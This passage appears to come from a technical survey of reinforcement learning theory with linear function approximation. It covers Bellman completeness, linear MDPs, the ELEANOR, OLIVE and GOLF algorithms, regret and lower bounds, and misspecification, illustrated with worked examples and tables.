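Take any weights w = (w₁, w₂) for step h+1. In state h, moving right is worth w₁ and the other two actions are worth 0, so V_w(h) = max(0, w₁). Likewise V_w(−h) = max(0, w₂), and V_w is 0 in every state between them. The learner can enter state h only by moving right from h−1, and state −h only by moving left from −(h−1). The backup is therefore max(0, w₁) at the first of these pairs, max(0, w₂) at the second and 0 at all others. The weights

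w′ = (max(0, w₁), max(0, w₂))

reproduce it exactly. At the last step the weights (r₊, r₋) reproduce the rewards, so ℐ = 0.

With r₊ = 1 and r₋ = −0.5, the optimal weights are (1, −0.5) at the last step and (1, 0) at every earlier one. Going left at an earlier step is worth 0 because a learner in state −N can refuse the final move and avoid the −0.5 reward.

The moves available at step N lead with certainty to 2N+1 different states, so the transition matrix has rank 2N+1 and a linear MDP would need at least that many features. For N = 1,000, that is 2,001 features instead of 2. As an approximately linear MDP with the two features, the walk has ζ = 1, the worst possible value for transitions, because any linear model assigns probability zero to every next state after a move with features (0, 0), while the true probabilities sum to one. Value iteration is unaffected because the states that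 the two features fail to distinguish all have value 0 for every w.

### The linear-quadratic regulator

The linear-quadratic regulator is a standard problem in control theory, and both Mhammedi and colleagues and Brantley and Kakade list it as an example of linear Bellman completeness. In a scalar version, the state s and the action a are real numbers, the next state is

s′ = s + a + ξ,

where ξ is noise with mean 0 and variance σ², and the reward is −s² − a². The learner wants to keep the state near zero without large actions. The features are φ(s,a) = (1, s², sa, a²), so

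Q_w(s,a) = w₁ + w₂s² + w₃sa + w₄a².

Whether this has a maximum over a depends on w:

| Weights | Maximum over a |
|---|---|
| w₄ < 0 | Exists for every s, at a = −w₃s/(2w₄) |
| w₄ = 0 and w₃ = 0 | Exists for every s, because a has no effect |
| w₄ = 0 and w₃ ≠ 0 | Infinite for every s except 0 |
| w₄ > 0 | Infinite for every s |

Where the maximum exists, V_w(s) = w₁ + ps², with p = w₂ − w₃²/(4w₄) if w₄ is negative and p = w₂ if w₃ and w₄ are both zero. The expected value of (s + a + ξ)² is s² + 2sa + a² + σ², so the backup is again a quadratic with the same four features, and its weights are

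w′ = (w₁ + pσ², p − 1, 2p, p − 1).

The next backup also needs a maximum, which exists for w′ only if p < 1, so completeness fails if w may be any vector in four dimensions. It holds on the smaller set of weights for which the maximum exists and p ≤ 0. One backup turns p into −(1−2p)/(1−p), which is again at most 0, so exact value iteration stays in this set. Starting from the zero function, p takes the values −1, −1.5, −1.6, −1.615, …, approaching −1.618. LSVI with noisy data can leave the set, and a positive estimate of w₄ would make the next target infinite.

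With Gaussian noise, different values of s + a give infinitely many linearly independent next-state distributions, so the regulator is not a linear MDP for any finite number of features. It also does not fit the definition with a bound D, because the only quadratics that stay bounded over all real s and a are constants. Restricting a to an interval such as [−1, 1] does not fix this, because for large s the best action is then at an end of the interval, and V_w has a term proportional to |s| that the features cannot express. The regulator is complete in the algebraic sense, but results that assume bounded features and Q-functions do not automatically apply to it.

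### Grouping states

Grouping states is a more ordinary way to get a complete class. Chen and Jiang (2019), in *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, considered functions that are constant within each group for each action, which amounts to one feature per group-action pair. They proved that this class is complete exactly when the grouping is a bisimulation, meaning that any two states in the same group have, for every action, the same reward and the same probability of moving into each group.

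A bisimulation does not restrict which state within a group comes next. Suppose a state consists of a position in a board game and the date, which has no effect on the game. Grouping states by position gives a complete class but not a linear MDP, because two states with the same position and different dates have the same features but lead to states with different dates. A linear MDP would need extra features to predict the date.

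### Linear Q-functions for every policy

If ℐ = 0, then Q∗ is linear, since value iteration starts from zero and every backup stays linear. In a linear MDP, Q^π is also linear for every policy π. Zanette and colleagues proved that ℐ = 0 does not imply that Q^π is linear for every π, and that the converse is also false.

Their example for the first claim has two separate corridors, A and B, each H states long, with the same features and rewards. The learner starts in one of them and has a single action, with feature 1, until the last state. There it chooses between two actions, one with feature 0 and reward 0, the other with feature 1 and reward 1. For any last-step weight w, both final states have the value max(0, w), which is also the right weight for the step before. At earlier steps the backup leaves the weight unchanged, so ℐ = 0. A policy that takes the rewarding action at the end of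 A and the other action at the end of B has value 1 in A and 0 in B. The features before the last step are identical in both corridors, so no weight fits both values.

This policy is unlike anything LSVI would produce, because it treats two identical choices differently. Policies that are greedy with respect to linear functions do have linear Q-functions if there are no ties. To see why, suppose there are finitely many states and actions, and π picks the action with the largest φ(s′,a)ᵀw in each next state s′. Changing w to w + εv for a tiny ε does not change any choice, so

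V_{w+εv}(s′) − V_w(s′) = ε φ(s′,π(s′))ᵀv.

When ℐ = 0, both terms on the left have expected values that are linear in φₕ(s,a). The expected value of φ(s′,π(s′))ᵀv is therefore also linear for every v, and backward induction from the last step shows that Q^π is linear. The algorithm of Mhammedi and colleagues relies on this property of greedy policies.

Conversely, Q^π can be linear for every policy even when the inherent Bellman error is not zero. Consider a chain in which all rewards are zero and both actions lead to the next state, with features +1 and −1 for the two actions. Every policy has Q^π = 0, which is linear. But the next-step weight w = 1 gives V_w = 1, so the backup is 1 for both actions, while any linear function gives them opposite values. The best linear fit is therefore zero, with an error of 1. The two-state example, which has only one policy, also shows this.

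Requiring Q^π to be linear for every policy concerns only the true value functions of policies, whereas zero inherent Bellman error concerns every linear function. It includes functions that are not the value function of any policy because LSVI's noisy estimates are such functions. Zanette and colleagues conclude that the two conditions favour different algorithms. With ℐ = 0, approximate value iteration converges to the best policy. If every Q^π is linear, they recommend approximate policy iteration, which estimates the Q-function of the current policy, switches to the greedy policy for that estimate, and repeats.

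Brantley and Kakade order such assumptions from weakest to strongest, with linear Q^π for every policy just below completeness. The counterexamples show that neither of these two assumptions implies the other, so their order reflects how much each one helps a learner.

### Adding features can break completeness

The two-state example has already shown that adding a feature can increase the inherent Bellman error. Chen and Jiang state the general rule that adding functions never hurts realizability but may break completeness. A further feature can also restore completeness, as the last row shows:

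| Features | Functions in the class | Backup | Closed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Yes |
| (1, 2) | (w, 2w) | (2γw, 2γw) | No |
| (1, 2) and (1, 1) | (w+v, 2w+v) | (2γw+γv, 2γw+γv) | Yes |

The last class is closed because it contains every function on two states, but adding a constant feature also works in a larger MDP. If a million states all lead to x₂ with zero reward, the backup of any function is the same number in every state. Adding a constant feature to a class with one arbitrary feature therefore makes it closed, with only two weights.

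Other repairs can require many more features. As *Risk Bounds and Rademacher Complexity in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explains, a new function at step h requires good approximations of its backups at step h−1, which in turn need their own backups approximated at step h−2, and so on to the first step. If the learner has no choice of action, one extra feature per earlier step is enough. With a choice, the backup takes a maximum over actions that involves both the new and old features, and each combination of weights can produce a different function to fit. The number of extra features needed may then be infinite. Adding features is safe only at step 1, because no earlier step has to fit their backups.

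Linear MDPs do not have this problem, because the backups of any new functions already lie in the old class. If someone adds a feature, the old factorisation still works with zeros in the new coordinates of μₕ and θₕ, provided the extended φ still satisfies any limit on its length.

Outside linear MDPs, then, using a richer function class does not reliably fix a poor fit. Jiang and Xie give this as one reason why choosing a class from data is hard.

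The table lists the implications for a fixed set of features. The two middle conditions together do not imply a linear MDP. The walk on a line satisfies both, since every Q^π there is zero except at the two outermost moves, but it is not a linear MDP.

| Condition | Implies | Does not imply |
|---|---|---|
| Linear MDP | All three conditions below | |
| ℐ = 0 | Q∗ is linear | Linear MDP (walk on a line); linear Q^π for every policy (two corridors) |
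| Q^π is linear for every policy | Q∗ is linear | Linear MDP or ℐ = 0 (chain with features +1 and −1) |
| Q∗ is linear | | Linear Q^π for every policy (two corridors); ℐ = 0 (chain with features +1 and −1) |

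## 2020 to 2024: exploration without bonuses, and the ELEANOR algorithm

An algorithm that relies only on low inherent Bellman error cannot explore the way LSVI-UCB does, because bonuses and caps make the value estimates non-linear. The condition covers only backups of linear functions, and Zanette and colleagues warn that for other functions, errors can grow exponentially with the number of steps.

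### How a bonus goes wrong

A small example shows the problem. The state is a number x equal to −1, 0 or 1, and it stays the same for the whole episode. There is one action, every reward is zero, and the only feature is φ = x. The backup of wx is wx, so ℐ = 0. (This is not a linear MDP, because moves that lead with certainty to three different states would need three features.)

Suppose that all past episodes started at x = 1, and that the bonus there is now b at every step. The bonus depends on x only through x², so it is b at x = −1 too. LSVI-UCB works backwards from the last step and, if we ignore the small effect of λ, gets these estimates:

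| Step | Weight from regression | Estimate at x = 1 | Estimate at x = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H | 0 | b | b |
| H−1 | b | 2b | 0 |
| H−2 | 2b | 3b | −b |

The bonus at x = 1 enters the regression targets and raises the weight, which lowers the estimate at x = −1. By step H−2 that estimate is below the true value of zero, so it is no longer optimistic, even though the data contain no noise.

### ELEANOR's optimisation problem

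Zanette and colleagues' algorithm, ELEANOR, perturbs the weights instead of the values, so every estimate stays linear. At the start of episode k it observes the first state s₁ and chooses a perturbation ξₕ for all H steps together. It maximises

max over a of φ₁(s₁,a)ᵀw̄₁

subject to four constraints at every step h:

- ŵₕ = Λₕ⁻¹ Σᵢ φᵢ [ rᵢ + V_w̄(sᵢ′) ], where V_w̄ uses the weights w̄ₕ₊₁,
- w̄ₕ = ŵₕ + ξₕ,
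- √(ξₕᵀΛₕξₕ) ≤ Rₕ,
- w̄ₕ ∈ ℬₕ.

The first line is the usual ridge regression on the k−1 stored episodes, with w̄ set to zero after the last step. The second adds the perturbation ξₕ. The third keeps ξₕ inside an ellipsoid that is narrow in directions with plenty of data and wide in the others. The last line replaces LSVI-UCB's cap, which cuts off values state by state, with a constraint that excludes weights whose Q-values leave the allowed range. Enforcing this constraint exactly would require checking every state-action pair, but a simple limit on the length of w̄ₕ gives the same regret bound. ELEANOR then plays the greedy policy for the weights w̄ₕ.

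The radius of the ellipsoid has three parts:

Rₕ = noise + √λ · (largest allowed length of the weights) + √k·ℐ.

The noise part is of order √dₕ, where dₕ is the number of features at step h. The regularisation part is at most √dₕ if λ = 1 and the weights have length at most √dₕ. The last part allows for misspecification, so ELEANOR needs ℐ, or an upper bound on it, as an input.

The largest value of φᵀξ over the ellipsoid is Rₕ√(φᵀΛₕ⁻¹φ), which has the same form as LSVI-UCB's bonus. In effect, LSVI-UCB picks a new ξ for every state-action pair, while ELEANOR has to use the same ξₕ for all pairs at a step. In the example above, ξₕ is a single number. If the episode starts at x = 1, ELEANOR makes it positive at every step, which overestimates the value at x = 1 and underestimates it at x = −1. If the episode starts at x = −1, it does the reverse. A linear function often cannot be optimistic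 everywhere, so ELEANOR is designed to be optimistic only at s₁, and at later steps it may take actions whose values it has underestimated.

The perturbations must be chosen together because ξₕ₊₁ changes the regression targets at step h, and through them the targets at all earlier steps. No known algorithm solves this joint optimization problem efficiently in general.

ELEANOR's optimization problem does not have to be solved in every episode. Qiao and colleagues keep the old policy until the determinant of some Λₕ has doubled, the same rule that LSVI-UCB++ uses, and get the same regret bound as ELEANOR. With 25 features at each of 10 steps, this means solving the problem at most about 4,000 times in a million episodes. They also prove that when ℐ = 0, any algorithm whose regret grows more slowly than K must change its policy at least on the order of Σdₕ times, where Σdₕ is 250 in this example.

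### Why the estimate is nearly optimistic

The proof starts from the weights w∗ that value iteration would find with unlimited data. These weights are zero after the last step. At each earlier step h, w∗ₕ is the weight vector in ℬₕ whose Q-function is closest, in the worst case over state-action pairs, to the backup of the Q-function with weights w∗ₕ₊₁. Each step adds an error of at most ℐ, and the exact backup never enlarges the errors from later steps, so the Q-function with these weights is within Hℐ of Q∗ at step 1.

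Zanette and colleagues show that with high probability these weights satisfy all of ELEANOR's constraints. If w̄ₕ₊₁ = w∗ₕ₊₁, the regression at step h returns w∗ₕ plus an error, and setting ξₕ to minus that error gives w̄ₕ = w∗ₕ. The constraints allow this ξₕ if the error fits in the ellipsoid, and they chose the three parts of Rₕ so that it does. For the misspecification part, they treat the k−1 approximation errors in the targets as one vector. Each entry is at most ℐ in absolute value, so the vector's length is at most √k·ℐ. Regression acts on this vector like a projection, which cannot make it longer.

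Since ELEANOR maximises the value of s₁ over everything that satisfies the constraints, its maximum is at least the value that w∗ gives. So

V̄₁(s₁) ≥ V∗₁(s₁) − Hℐ,

where V̄ and Q̄ are the functions that ELEANOR finds.

### Why errors add up

The loss in an episode is now at most Hℐ plus the amount by which V̄₁(s₁) exceeds what the policy really earns. An identity that Jamieson, in *Bellman Rank*, derives by following the policy one step at a time splits this excess exactly. If π is the greedy policy for Q̄, then

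V̄₁(s₁) − V^π₁(s₁) = Σₕ E[ Q̄ₕ(sₕ,aₕ) − (𝒯ₕQ̄ₕ₊₁)(sₕ,aₕ) ],

where the states and actions are those that π visits. Each bracket is a Bellman error, the gap between an estimate and the backup of the next one.

The two-step example from the beginning can serve as a check. Its single feature equals Q∗. With a weight of 1.1 at both steps, the predicted value of going right is 1.1 × 0.86 = 0.946, but the policy's expected return is 0.86. The Bellman error at step 1 is zero because the backup of the inflated step-2 values is also 0.946. The average error at step 2 is 0.1 × 0.86 = 0.086, which equals the difference between the predicted value and the expected return.

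The identity holds for any Q̄ and is useful only if the Bellman errors are small. Here low inherent Bellman error comes in. Q̄ₕ₊₁ is linear, so some linear function matches its backup to within ℐ, and ridge regression can find that function approximately. Adding the perturbation and the regression error gives

|Q̄ₕ − 𝒯ₕQ̄ₕ₊₁| ≤ ℐ + 2Rₕ√(φₕᵀΛₕ⁻¹φₕ)

at every state-action pair.

The term √k·ℐ in Rₕ grows with the number of episodes k, but, as with LSVI-UCB, √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ) shrinks to about √(dₕ/k) on average at the pairs the learner visits. Their product is about √dₕ·ℐ, which does not depend on k. Lattimore and Szepesvári had found the same factor √d for a learner with a generative model, which can choose the best-placed pairs to query. The factor is no larger here, even though an online learner cannot choose those pairs.

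### The regret bound in numbers

Summing over K episodes gives the main theorem. With values scaled to lie in [−1, 1], ELEANOR's regret is, with high probability,

Õ( Σₕ dₕ√K + Σₕ √dₕ·ℐK ).

The first term is the regret from learning, and the second is the regret from approximation error. Averaged over K episodes, the first shrinks like 1/√K and the second stays constant.

Suppose there are d = 25 features at every step, with H = 10 and ℐ = 0.001. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the approximation term is 10 × 5 × 0.001 = 0.05 per episode, fifty times the error of a single backup. The learning term is 250/√K per episode and falls to 0.05 only after 25 million episodes. If ℐ were 0.02, the approximation term alone would be 1, the largest possible value, and the guarantee would be of very little use.

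The omitted factors are not small either. After a million episodes, with a failure probability of 5%, the full formula for the noise part of Rₕ gives about 29 in this example, compared with √d = 5. So these figures are a guide to how the bound scales, but they don't predict how many episodes ELEANOR would need.

### How tight the bound is

Zanette and colleagues also prove a lower bound of the same form. For the learning term, they use a linear bandit with about Σdₕ features at step 1, followed by steps that have one feature each and no reward. By known results for linear bandits, regret is then at least of order Σdₕ√K once K exceeds roughly (Σdₕ)², so no better bound that depends only on Σdₕ is possible. But only step 1 is hard to learn in this example, so it does not by itself rule out a better bound when every step has the same number of features.

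For the approximation term, every second episode starts in a chain of misspecified bandits, a construction from Du and colleagues. Each bandit has A actions, only one of which gives any reward, and errors of size ℐ are enough to hide it from a linear fit, so the learner can only try actions one by one. This half of the argument requires K to be at most (A+1)/2, so for 25 million episodes each bandit needs about 50 million actions. With far fewer actions, a learner could eventually find the good one by trial and error. The example therefore shows that the factor √d is unavoidable for very large action sets, but leaves open whether it is unavoidable for small ones.

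### The factor √d saved on LSVI-UCB

Apart from questions of scale, every linear MDP has ℐ = 0, so ELEANOR's bound applies to linear MDPs. With rewards between 0 and 1 per step, the bound is dH²√K, compared with d³ᐟ²H²√K for LSVI-UCB. It is smaller by a factor of √d because the ε-cover no longer has to account for the matrix in the bonus. The noise part of Rₕ can therefore be as small as in a linear bandit.

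For d = 20 and H = 10, ELEANOR's bound is 2,000√K, compared with 8,944√K for LSVI-UCB. LSVI-UCB++ and VOQL have a smaller term that grows with K, but their large fixed terms keep their bounds above ELEANOR's until K exceeds about 10²¹. ELEANOR therefore has the best of these guarantees for any realistic number of episodes, even in linear MDPs. However, it isn't known to run in polynomial time, while LSVI-UCB does.

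ELEANOR's approximation term is also smaller by a factor of about √d in nearly linear MDPs, because of the projection argument. Zanette and colleagues point out that the same argument would improve the analysis of LSVI-UCB.

### A single step: misspecified linear bandits

If H = 1, there is no next state and no need to keep a value function linear. The reward is φ(s,a)ᵀθ + f(s,a) plus noise, where |f(s,a)| ≤ ℐ. The best ξ for each action then has a closed formula, and ELEANOR picks the action with the largest

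φ(s,a)ᵀŵ + R√(φ(s,a)ᵀΛ⁻¹φ(s,a)).

This is LinUCB, the standard bonus algorithm for linear bandits, with an extra term √k·ℐ in R. With d = 25 features and ℐ = 0.01, the extra term is 1 after 10,000 rounds and √d = 5 after 250,000. The typical bonus then levels off at around √d·ℐ = 0.05.

The regret is Õ(d√K + √d·ℐK). When ℐ reaches 1/√d, or 0.2 in this example, the second term is as large as K and the bound guarantees nothing. The algorithm is easy to run if there are not too many actions, and it was the first with such a guarantee for misspecified linear bandits in which the available features change from round to round. Lattimore and Szepesvári's method works without knowing ℐ but requires a fixed set of actions. They also proved that LinUCB can fail without the correction.

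### Other methods based on global optimism

*Contextual Decision Processes with Low Bellman Rank are PAC-Learnable* (Jiang, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2016) introduced OLIVE, an earlier algorithm that, like ELEANOR, is optimistic only about the first state. OLIVE starts with an arbitrary list of N candidate Q-functions that includes Q∗. In each round, it picks the remaining candidate that predicts the highest value for the first state and runs that candidate's greedy policy. If the policy earns about as much as predicted, OLIVE stops. Otherwise, it discards every candidate whose average Bellman error on the new data is far from zero. It keeps Q∗ because Q∗ has zero Bellman error under every policy.

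How many rounds this takes depends on the Bellman rank. Imagine a table for each step h with a row for each candidate f and a column for each candidate g. The entry is the average Bellman error of g on the state-action pairs that the greedy policy of f visits, and the Bellman rank is the largest rank of these tables. If ℐ = 0 and the candidates are linear, the entry equals

E_f[φₕ]ᵀ(wₕ − w′ₕ),

where E_f averages over the pairs that f's policy visits, wₕ is the weight vector of g, and w′ₕ is the weight vector of the backup of g's next-step function. The rank is therefore at most d. Each round tests the candidates along one direction E_f[φₕ], and after about d independent directions at each step no candidate with a large error can survive.

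OLIVE requires a low Bellman rank and a class that contains Q∗, but it does not require completeness. Its original bound is of order M²H³A·log N/ε² episodes for Bellman rank M and a total reward of at most 1. The factor A appears because the action at step h comes from g in the original definition, so the learner has to try actions at random there. Zanette and colleagues therefore ruled OLIVE out for very large action sets. Jamieson shows that taking the action from f instead, as in the definition used above, removes A. For linear functions, log N is about d per step, so the number of episodes grows at least like d³, compared with d² for ELEANOR. OLIVE also has no √K regret bound.

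*Bellman Eluder Dimension* (Jin, Liu and Miryoosefi, 2021) introduced GOLF, which extends ELEANOR to arbitrary function classes. GOLF keeps every candidate f that, at every step, fits its own regression targets almost as well as the best function in the class. It then picks the candidate with the highest value for the first state and plays that candidate's greedy policy for one episode. GOLF needs Q∗ to be in the class. It also needs completeness, which OLIVE does not, or at least a second known class that contains all the backups.

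GOLF's regret depends on the Bellman eluder dimension, which is the length of the longest sequence of policies in which every policy is new. A policy is new if some candidate has a small average Bellman error on the state-action pairs that each earlier policy visits, but a large one on those that this policy visits. This notion of newness generalises linear independence, and the dimension is at most the Bellman rank, up to a logarithm. With a total reward of at most 1, the regret is about H√(K·log N) times the square root of the dimension. For a complete linear class, both the dimension and log N are about d, so the regret is about Hd√K, the same as ELEANOR's with ℐ = 0. Like ELEANOR, GOLF must solve a problem that is intractable in general. *Thompson Sampling in Online RLHF with General Function Approximation* (2025) also uses the dimension to study reinforcement learning from human feedback.

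Du and colleagues proposed bilinear classes at about the same time. These keep the inner product between a vector for the policy and a vector for the candidate, but allow measures of error besides the Bellman error, so they also cover problems where the learner fits a model of the transitions instead of a Q-function. According to Jin, Liu and Miryoosefi, neither framework contains the other. Du and colleagues' algorithm is based on OLIVE and has similar guarantees, so it learns a complete linear class from polynomially many samples. GOLF has a sharper bound for these classes.

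### Different weights in different regions

All these results for linear classes use a single weight vector per step for the whole state-action space. In *Local Linearity*, Maran, Papini and colleagues (2024) divide the space at each step into n known regions and give each region its own weights. An MDP is locally linearizable if the inherent Bellman error of these piecewise linear functions is small. With one region, the definition reduces to that of Zanette and colleagues.

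ELEANOR can already handle this case. Give each region its own copy of the d features and set all the other copies to zero. The functions are then linear in nd features, and ℐ does not change. The regret becomes

Õ( Hnd√K + H√(nd)·ℐK ).

The factor √n in the second term is wasteful. ELEANOR allows for a misspecification of √k·ℐ in every region, as if all k episodes had passed through it. The algorithm of Maran and colleagues, CINDERELLA, runs a separate regression in each region with its own ellipsoid. A region with Kⱼ visits then needs an allowance of only about √Kⱼ·ℐ and contributes √d·ℐKⱼ to the regret. The visits at each step add up to K, so the total is

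Õ( Hnd√K + H√d·ℐK ).

With d = 25, H = 10, ℐ = 0.001 and 100 regions, the approximation term is 0.05 per episode for CINDERELLA and 0.5 for ELEANOR. Both algorithms have the same learning term, and neither has an efficient implementation.

The difference matters most when states and actions are continuous, because the regions are then a design choice and there may have to be very many of them. Suppose a state-action pair consists of q numbers between −1 and 1, and the backup of any bounded function has ν bounded derivatives. Munos and Szepesvári had relied on the same kind of smoothness. Maran and colleagues cut the space into small cubes of width about ε and use the terms of a Taylor polynomial in each cube as features. The number of cubes grows like ε^(−q), while ℐ shrinks like ε^ν. Smaller cubes thus reduce the approximation term and increase the learning term. Balancing the two terms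 gives these growth rates for the regret:

| Method | Growth in K | ν = 2, q = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| ELEANOR with copied features | K^((ν+3q/2)/(2ν+q)) | K^1.1 |
| CINDERELLA | K^((ν+2q)/(2ν+2q)) | K^0.875 |

The first bound is useless whenever q is at least 2ν, as in this example, because regret can never exceed a constant times K. CINDERELLA's exponent is below 1 for every q and ν, so its average loss per episode tends to zero. The exponent approaches ½ for very smooth problems.

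Progress can still be extremely slow. If total loss grows as K^0.875, halving the average loss takes 256 times as many episodes. Each cube in this example has seven features, and for H = 10 the bound drops below K only after about 6 × 10¹⁴ episodes, even ignoring constants and logarithms.

The smoothness condition also requires the backups of all bounded functions to be smooth, much as a linear MDP makes them linear. A weaker condition, requiring only that smooth functions have smooth backups, would include Lipschitz MDPs, in which nearby state-action pairs have similar rewards and transitions. But Maran and colleagues had already shown that the worst-case regret in Lipschitz MDPs grows exponentially with H for any algorithm.

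## 2019 to 2026: how far the assumptions can be weakened

Linear MDPs and low inherent Bellman error are strong assumptions. Theorists can weaken them by allowing a larger approximation error, or by requiring only Q∗, or only the Q-functions of policies, to be linear. Each of these changes can raise the number of episodes needed from polynomial to exponential in d or H, and since 2019 researchers have worked out fairly precisely when that happens.

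### One rewarding path in a binary tree

Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, studied approximation error. They assumed that the total reward of an episode lies between 0 and 1 and that, for every policy π, some linear function is within δ of Q^π at every state-action pair. They proved that finding the linear function closest to Q∗ can take exponentially many episodes when δ is of order √(H/d), although a learner that already had this function could act greedily on it and lose at most 2Hδ.

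Their hard MDP is a binary tree with H levels of states. The learner starts at the root, and the two actions in each state lead deterministically to two different states on the next level. Exactly one of the 2^(H−1) states on the last level has a reward of 1, and all other rewards are zero. Without further information, the learner can only try the last-level states one at a time. It needs at least 0.45 × 2ᴴ episodes to find the reward with probability 0.9.

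Features could let the learner rule out many paths at once. The construction prevents this by giving each state s in the tree its own unit vector pₛ, chosen so that the inner product of any two of these vectors is between −δ and δ. A space of about 8 ln(n)/δ² dimensions has room for n such vectors. The feature vectors are (pₛ, 0) for the first action and (0, pₛ) for the second, so they have about 11H/δ² dimensions.

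On each level, only one state-action pair lies on the path to the reward. Q∗ is 1 at that pair and 0 at all others. If the weight vector equals that pair's feature vector, the linear prediction is exactly 1 at the pair and at most δ in absolute value everywhere else. For any other policy π, multiplying the weights by the value of Q^π at the pair predicts Q^π with an error of at most δ, so every Q^π is approximately linear. But the same features work wherever the reward is, so they contain no information about its location.

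With H = 50 and δ = 0.1, about 55,000 features are enough for this construction, and the learner needs about 5 × 10¹⁴ episodes. Vectors drawn at random from the unit sphere have the required inner products with probability at least ½, so producing bad features doesn't take careful design.

Du and colleagues suggest that the difficulty behind the lower bound is a mismatch of distributions. Regression would find good weights from data on the right state-action pairs, but the learner does not know which pairs those are. Exploration in the usual sense is not the obstacle, because the lower bound holds even if the learner knows the whole tree except where the reward is.

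The same tree is also an approximately linear MDP in a sense that Du and colleagues call weak, because the features predict the probability of each next state to within δ. This does not contradict the guarantee for LSVI-UCB, which requires the total variation distance to be at most ζ. When a level has billions of states, errors of up to δ in each probability can add up to far more than 1.

They also considered an assumption about the best policy alone, that for some weights w the best action in every state is the one with the largest φ(s,a)ᵀw. The tree satisfies this exactly with a single feature, equal to +1 for one action and −1 for the other. On each level the sign of the weight picks the right action on the rewarding path, and off that path both actions have value zero. The learner still needs on the order of 2ᴴ episodes. A similar bound holds when every state has a unique best action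 with a clear margin over the others. By contrast, a learner that observes an expert following the best policy needs only polynomially many demonstrations.

### Learning below the threshold

Van Roy and Dong (2019), in *Comments on the Du-Kakade-Wang-Yang Lower Bounds*, reduced the problem to a bandit with N actions, one with reward 1 and the rest with reward 0. Nearly orthogonal d-dimensional features can fit these rewards to within ε if ε√d is at least √(8 ln N). Such features can be chosen without knowing which action has the reward, so they don't help the learner find it. If ε√d is much smaller, any features that fit the rewards to within ε must depend on which action has the reward.

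They proved that learning is then fast, at least when rewards have no noise. Their learner keeps every weight vector of length at most 1 whose squared errors on the t outcomes so far sum to at most ε²t, and tries the action for which the remaining vectors' predictions differ most. If they differ by 2ε√t or more, the action's features lie in a direction that the data cover poorly, and adding them multiplies the determinant of the regularised data matrix by at least 3/2. This can happen at most 3d ln(1 + 1/(dε²)) times, after which the predictions differ little for any action.

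For d = 100 and ε = 0.001, the learner finds an action within about 0.11 of the best in at most 2,763 trials, however many actions there are. However, the final loss is about a hundred times ε. Part of this factor is √d = 10, and the rest comes from constants and a logarithm.

Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz (2020) showed that √d is the right factor and extended the analysis to MDPs with a generative model. *Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions* (Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári, 2020) restates the central step. The learner picks at most 4d log log d + 16 state-action pairs and gives them weights ρⱼ that sum to 1. It chooses the pairs and weights so that φᵀG⁻¹φ ≤ 2d for the feature vector φ of every pair in the MDP, where G = Σρⱼφⱼφⱼᵀ. It then measures values at the chosen pairs and fits a linear function by weighted least squares.

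An error eⱼ at pair j shifts the prediction at a pair with features φ by ρⱼeⱼφᵀG⁻¹φⱼ. If every eⱼ is at most ε, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds the total shift by

ε√(φᵀG⁻¹φ) ≤ ε√(2d).

The prediction is off by at most ε(1 + √(2d)), including the approximation error at the new pair. For d = 50 and ε = 0.01, the error is at most 0.11, and the prediction uses at most 288 pairs.

If every Q^π is nearly linear, the learner can run policy iteration and repeat this step in each round, using the simulator to estimate Q^π for its current policy at the chosen pairs. Estimates from earlier rounds affect which policy it evaluates but do not enter the regression targets, so the factor √d does not compound from step to step as it can in value iteration. Ignoring powers of the horizon, the bound on the final loss is of order √d·ε, the same dependence on d that ELEANOR has online. In the tree, where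 ε is of order √(H/d), this bound exceeds the largest possible reward and is therefore vacuous.

### Sparse weights

A learner needs exponentially many samples to get below a loss of order √d·ε unless the problem has more structure. *Misspecified Q-Learning with Sparse Linear Function Approximation* (Du, Yang and Wang, 2025) assumes that the weights which approximate Q∗ to within ε have at most k nonzero entries at each step. In the binary tree, the weight vector equals one of exponentially many feature vectors, which are random unit vectors with no zero entries. Sparse weights leave far fewer possibilities. With d = 1,000 and k = 2, there are 499,500 choices for the two nonzero positions, and a fine grid covers the possible values at each position.

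For bandits, Dong and Yang had already found in 2023 that about (d/ε)ᵏ samples give a loss of order ε. Applying such a method backwards through an MDP, one step at a time, fails because the error can double at each step, which over 20 steps would turn ε into about a million ε. Du, Yang and Wang prove that this doubling is unavoidable. Even with a single feature, estimating the rewards of all n actions with error below 2ε takes at least 0.9n trials. OLIVE avoids the exponential growth, but its guarantee for these problems is a loss of order H√d·ε.

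Their algorithm works forwards and keeps a separate list of candidate weight vectors for each step. At each step it picks the candidate that predicts the highest average value over the states its earlier choices lead to. It then compares each candidate's prediction with the observed reward plus the value that the next step's candidate predicts.

Suppose the prediction at step h is too high by clearly more than 2ε. The correct weights for step h+1 are still on that step's list, so the candidate chosen there predicts a value at least as high as theirs. The overestimate must therefore come from the candidate at step h, which the algorithm can discard. Each round either removes a candidate or ends with a policy that loses about 2Hε, plus statistical errors that shrink with more data.

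The number of samples grows like dᵏ, so the method is polynomial only for a fixed k. With d = 1,000, dᵏ is 10⁶ for k = 2 and 10¹⁵ for k = 5.

Any algorithm that reduces the loss from order Hε to order Hε/C requires a number of samples exponential in C. The proof divides the horizon into H/C blocks of C steps each. Each block is a small binary tree with a reward of ε at the end of one path. A single fixed feature approximates Q∗ to within ε no matter which paths have the rewards, so a learner has to search each block by brute force. Du, Yang and Wang mention that Amortila and colleagues (2024) also reached a loss of order Hε, without sparsity, by assuming that a single data distribution can cover what all policies visit.

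### Errors along the learner's own path

Jin and colleagues noticed that their regret proof needs linear backups only for the estimates the algorithm computes. Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026) turn this observation into a definition in *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification*. Write Q̃ₖ,ₕ₊₁ for the learner's estimate for step h+1 in episode k. For every k and h, their condition requires some function in the class for step h to be within ζ of the backup of Q̃ₖ,ₕ₊₁ at every state-action pair.

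A modified objective, common in fine-tuning language models, subtracts a penalty when the policy departs from a given reference policy. The backup then replaces the maximum over next actions with a smooth average that gives more weight to actions with high estimated values and to actions that are likely under the reference policy.

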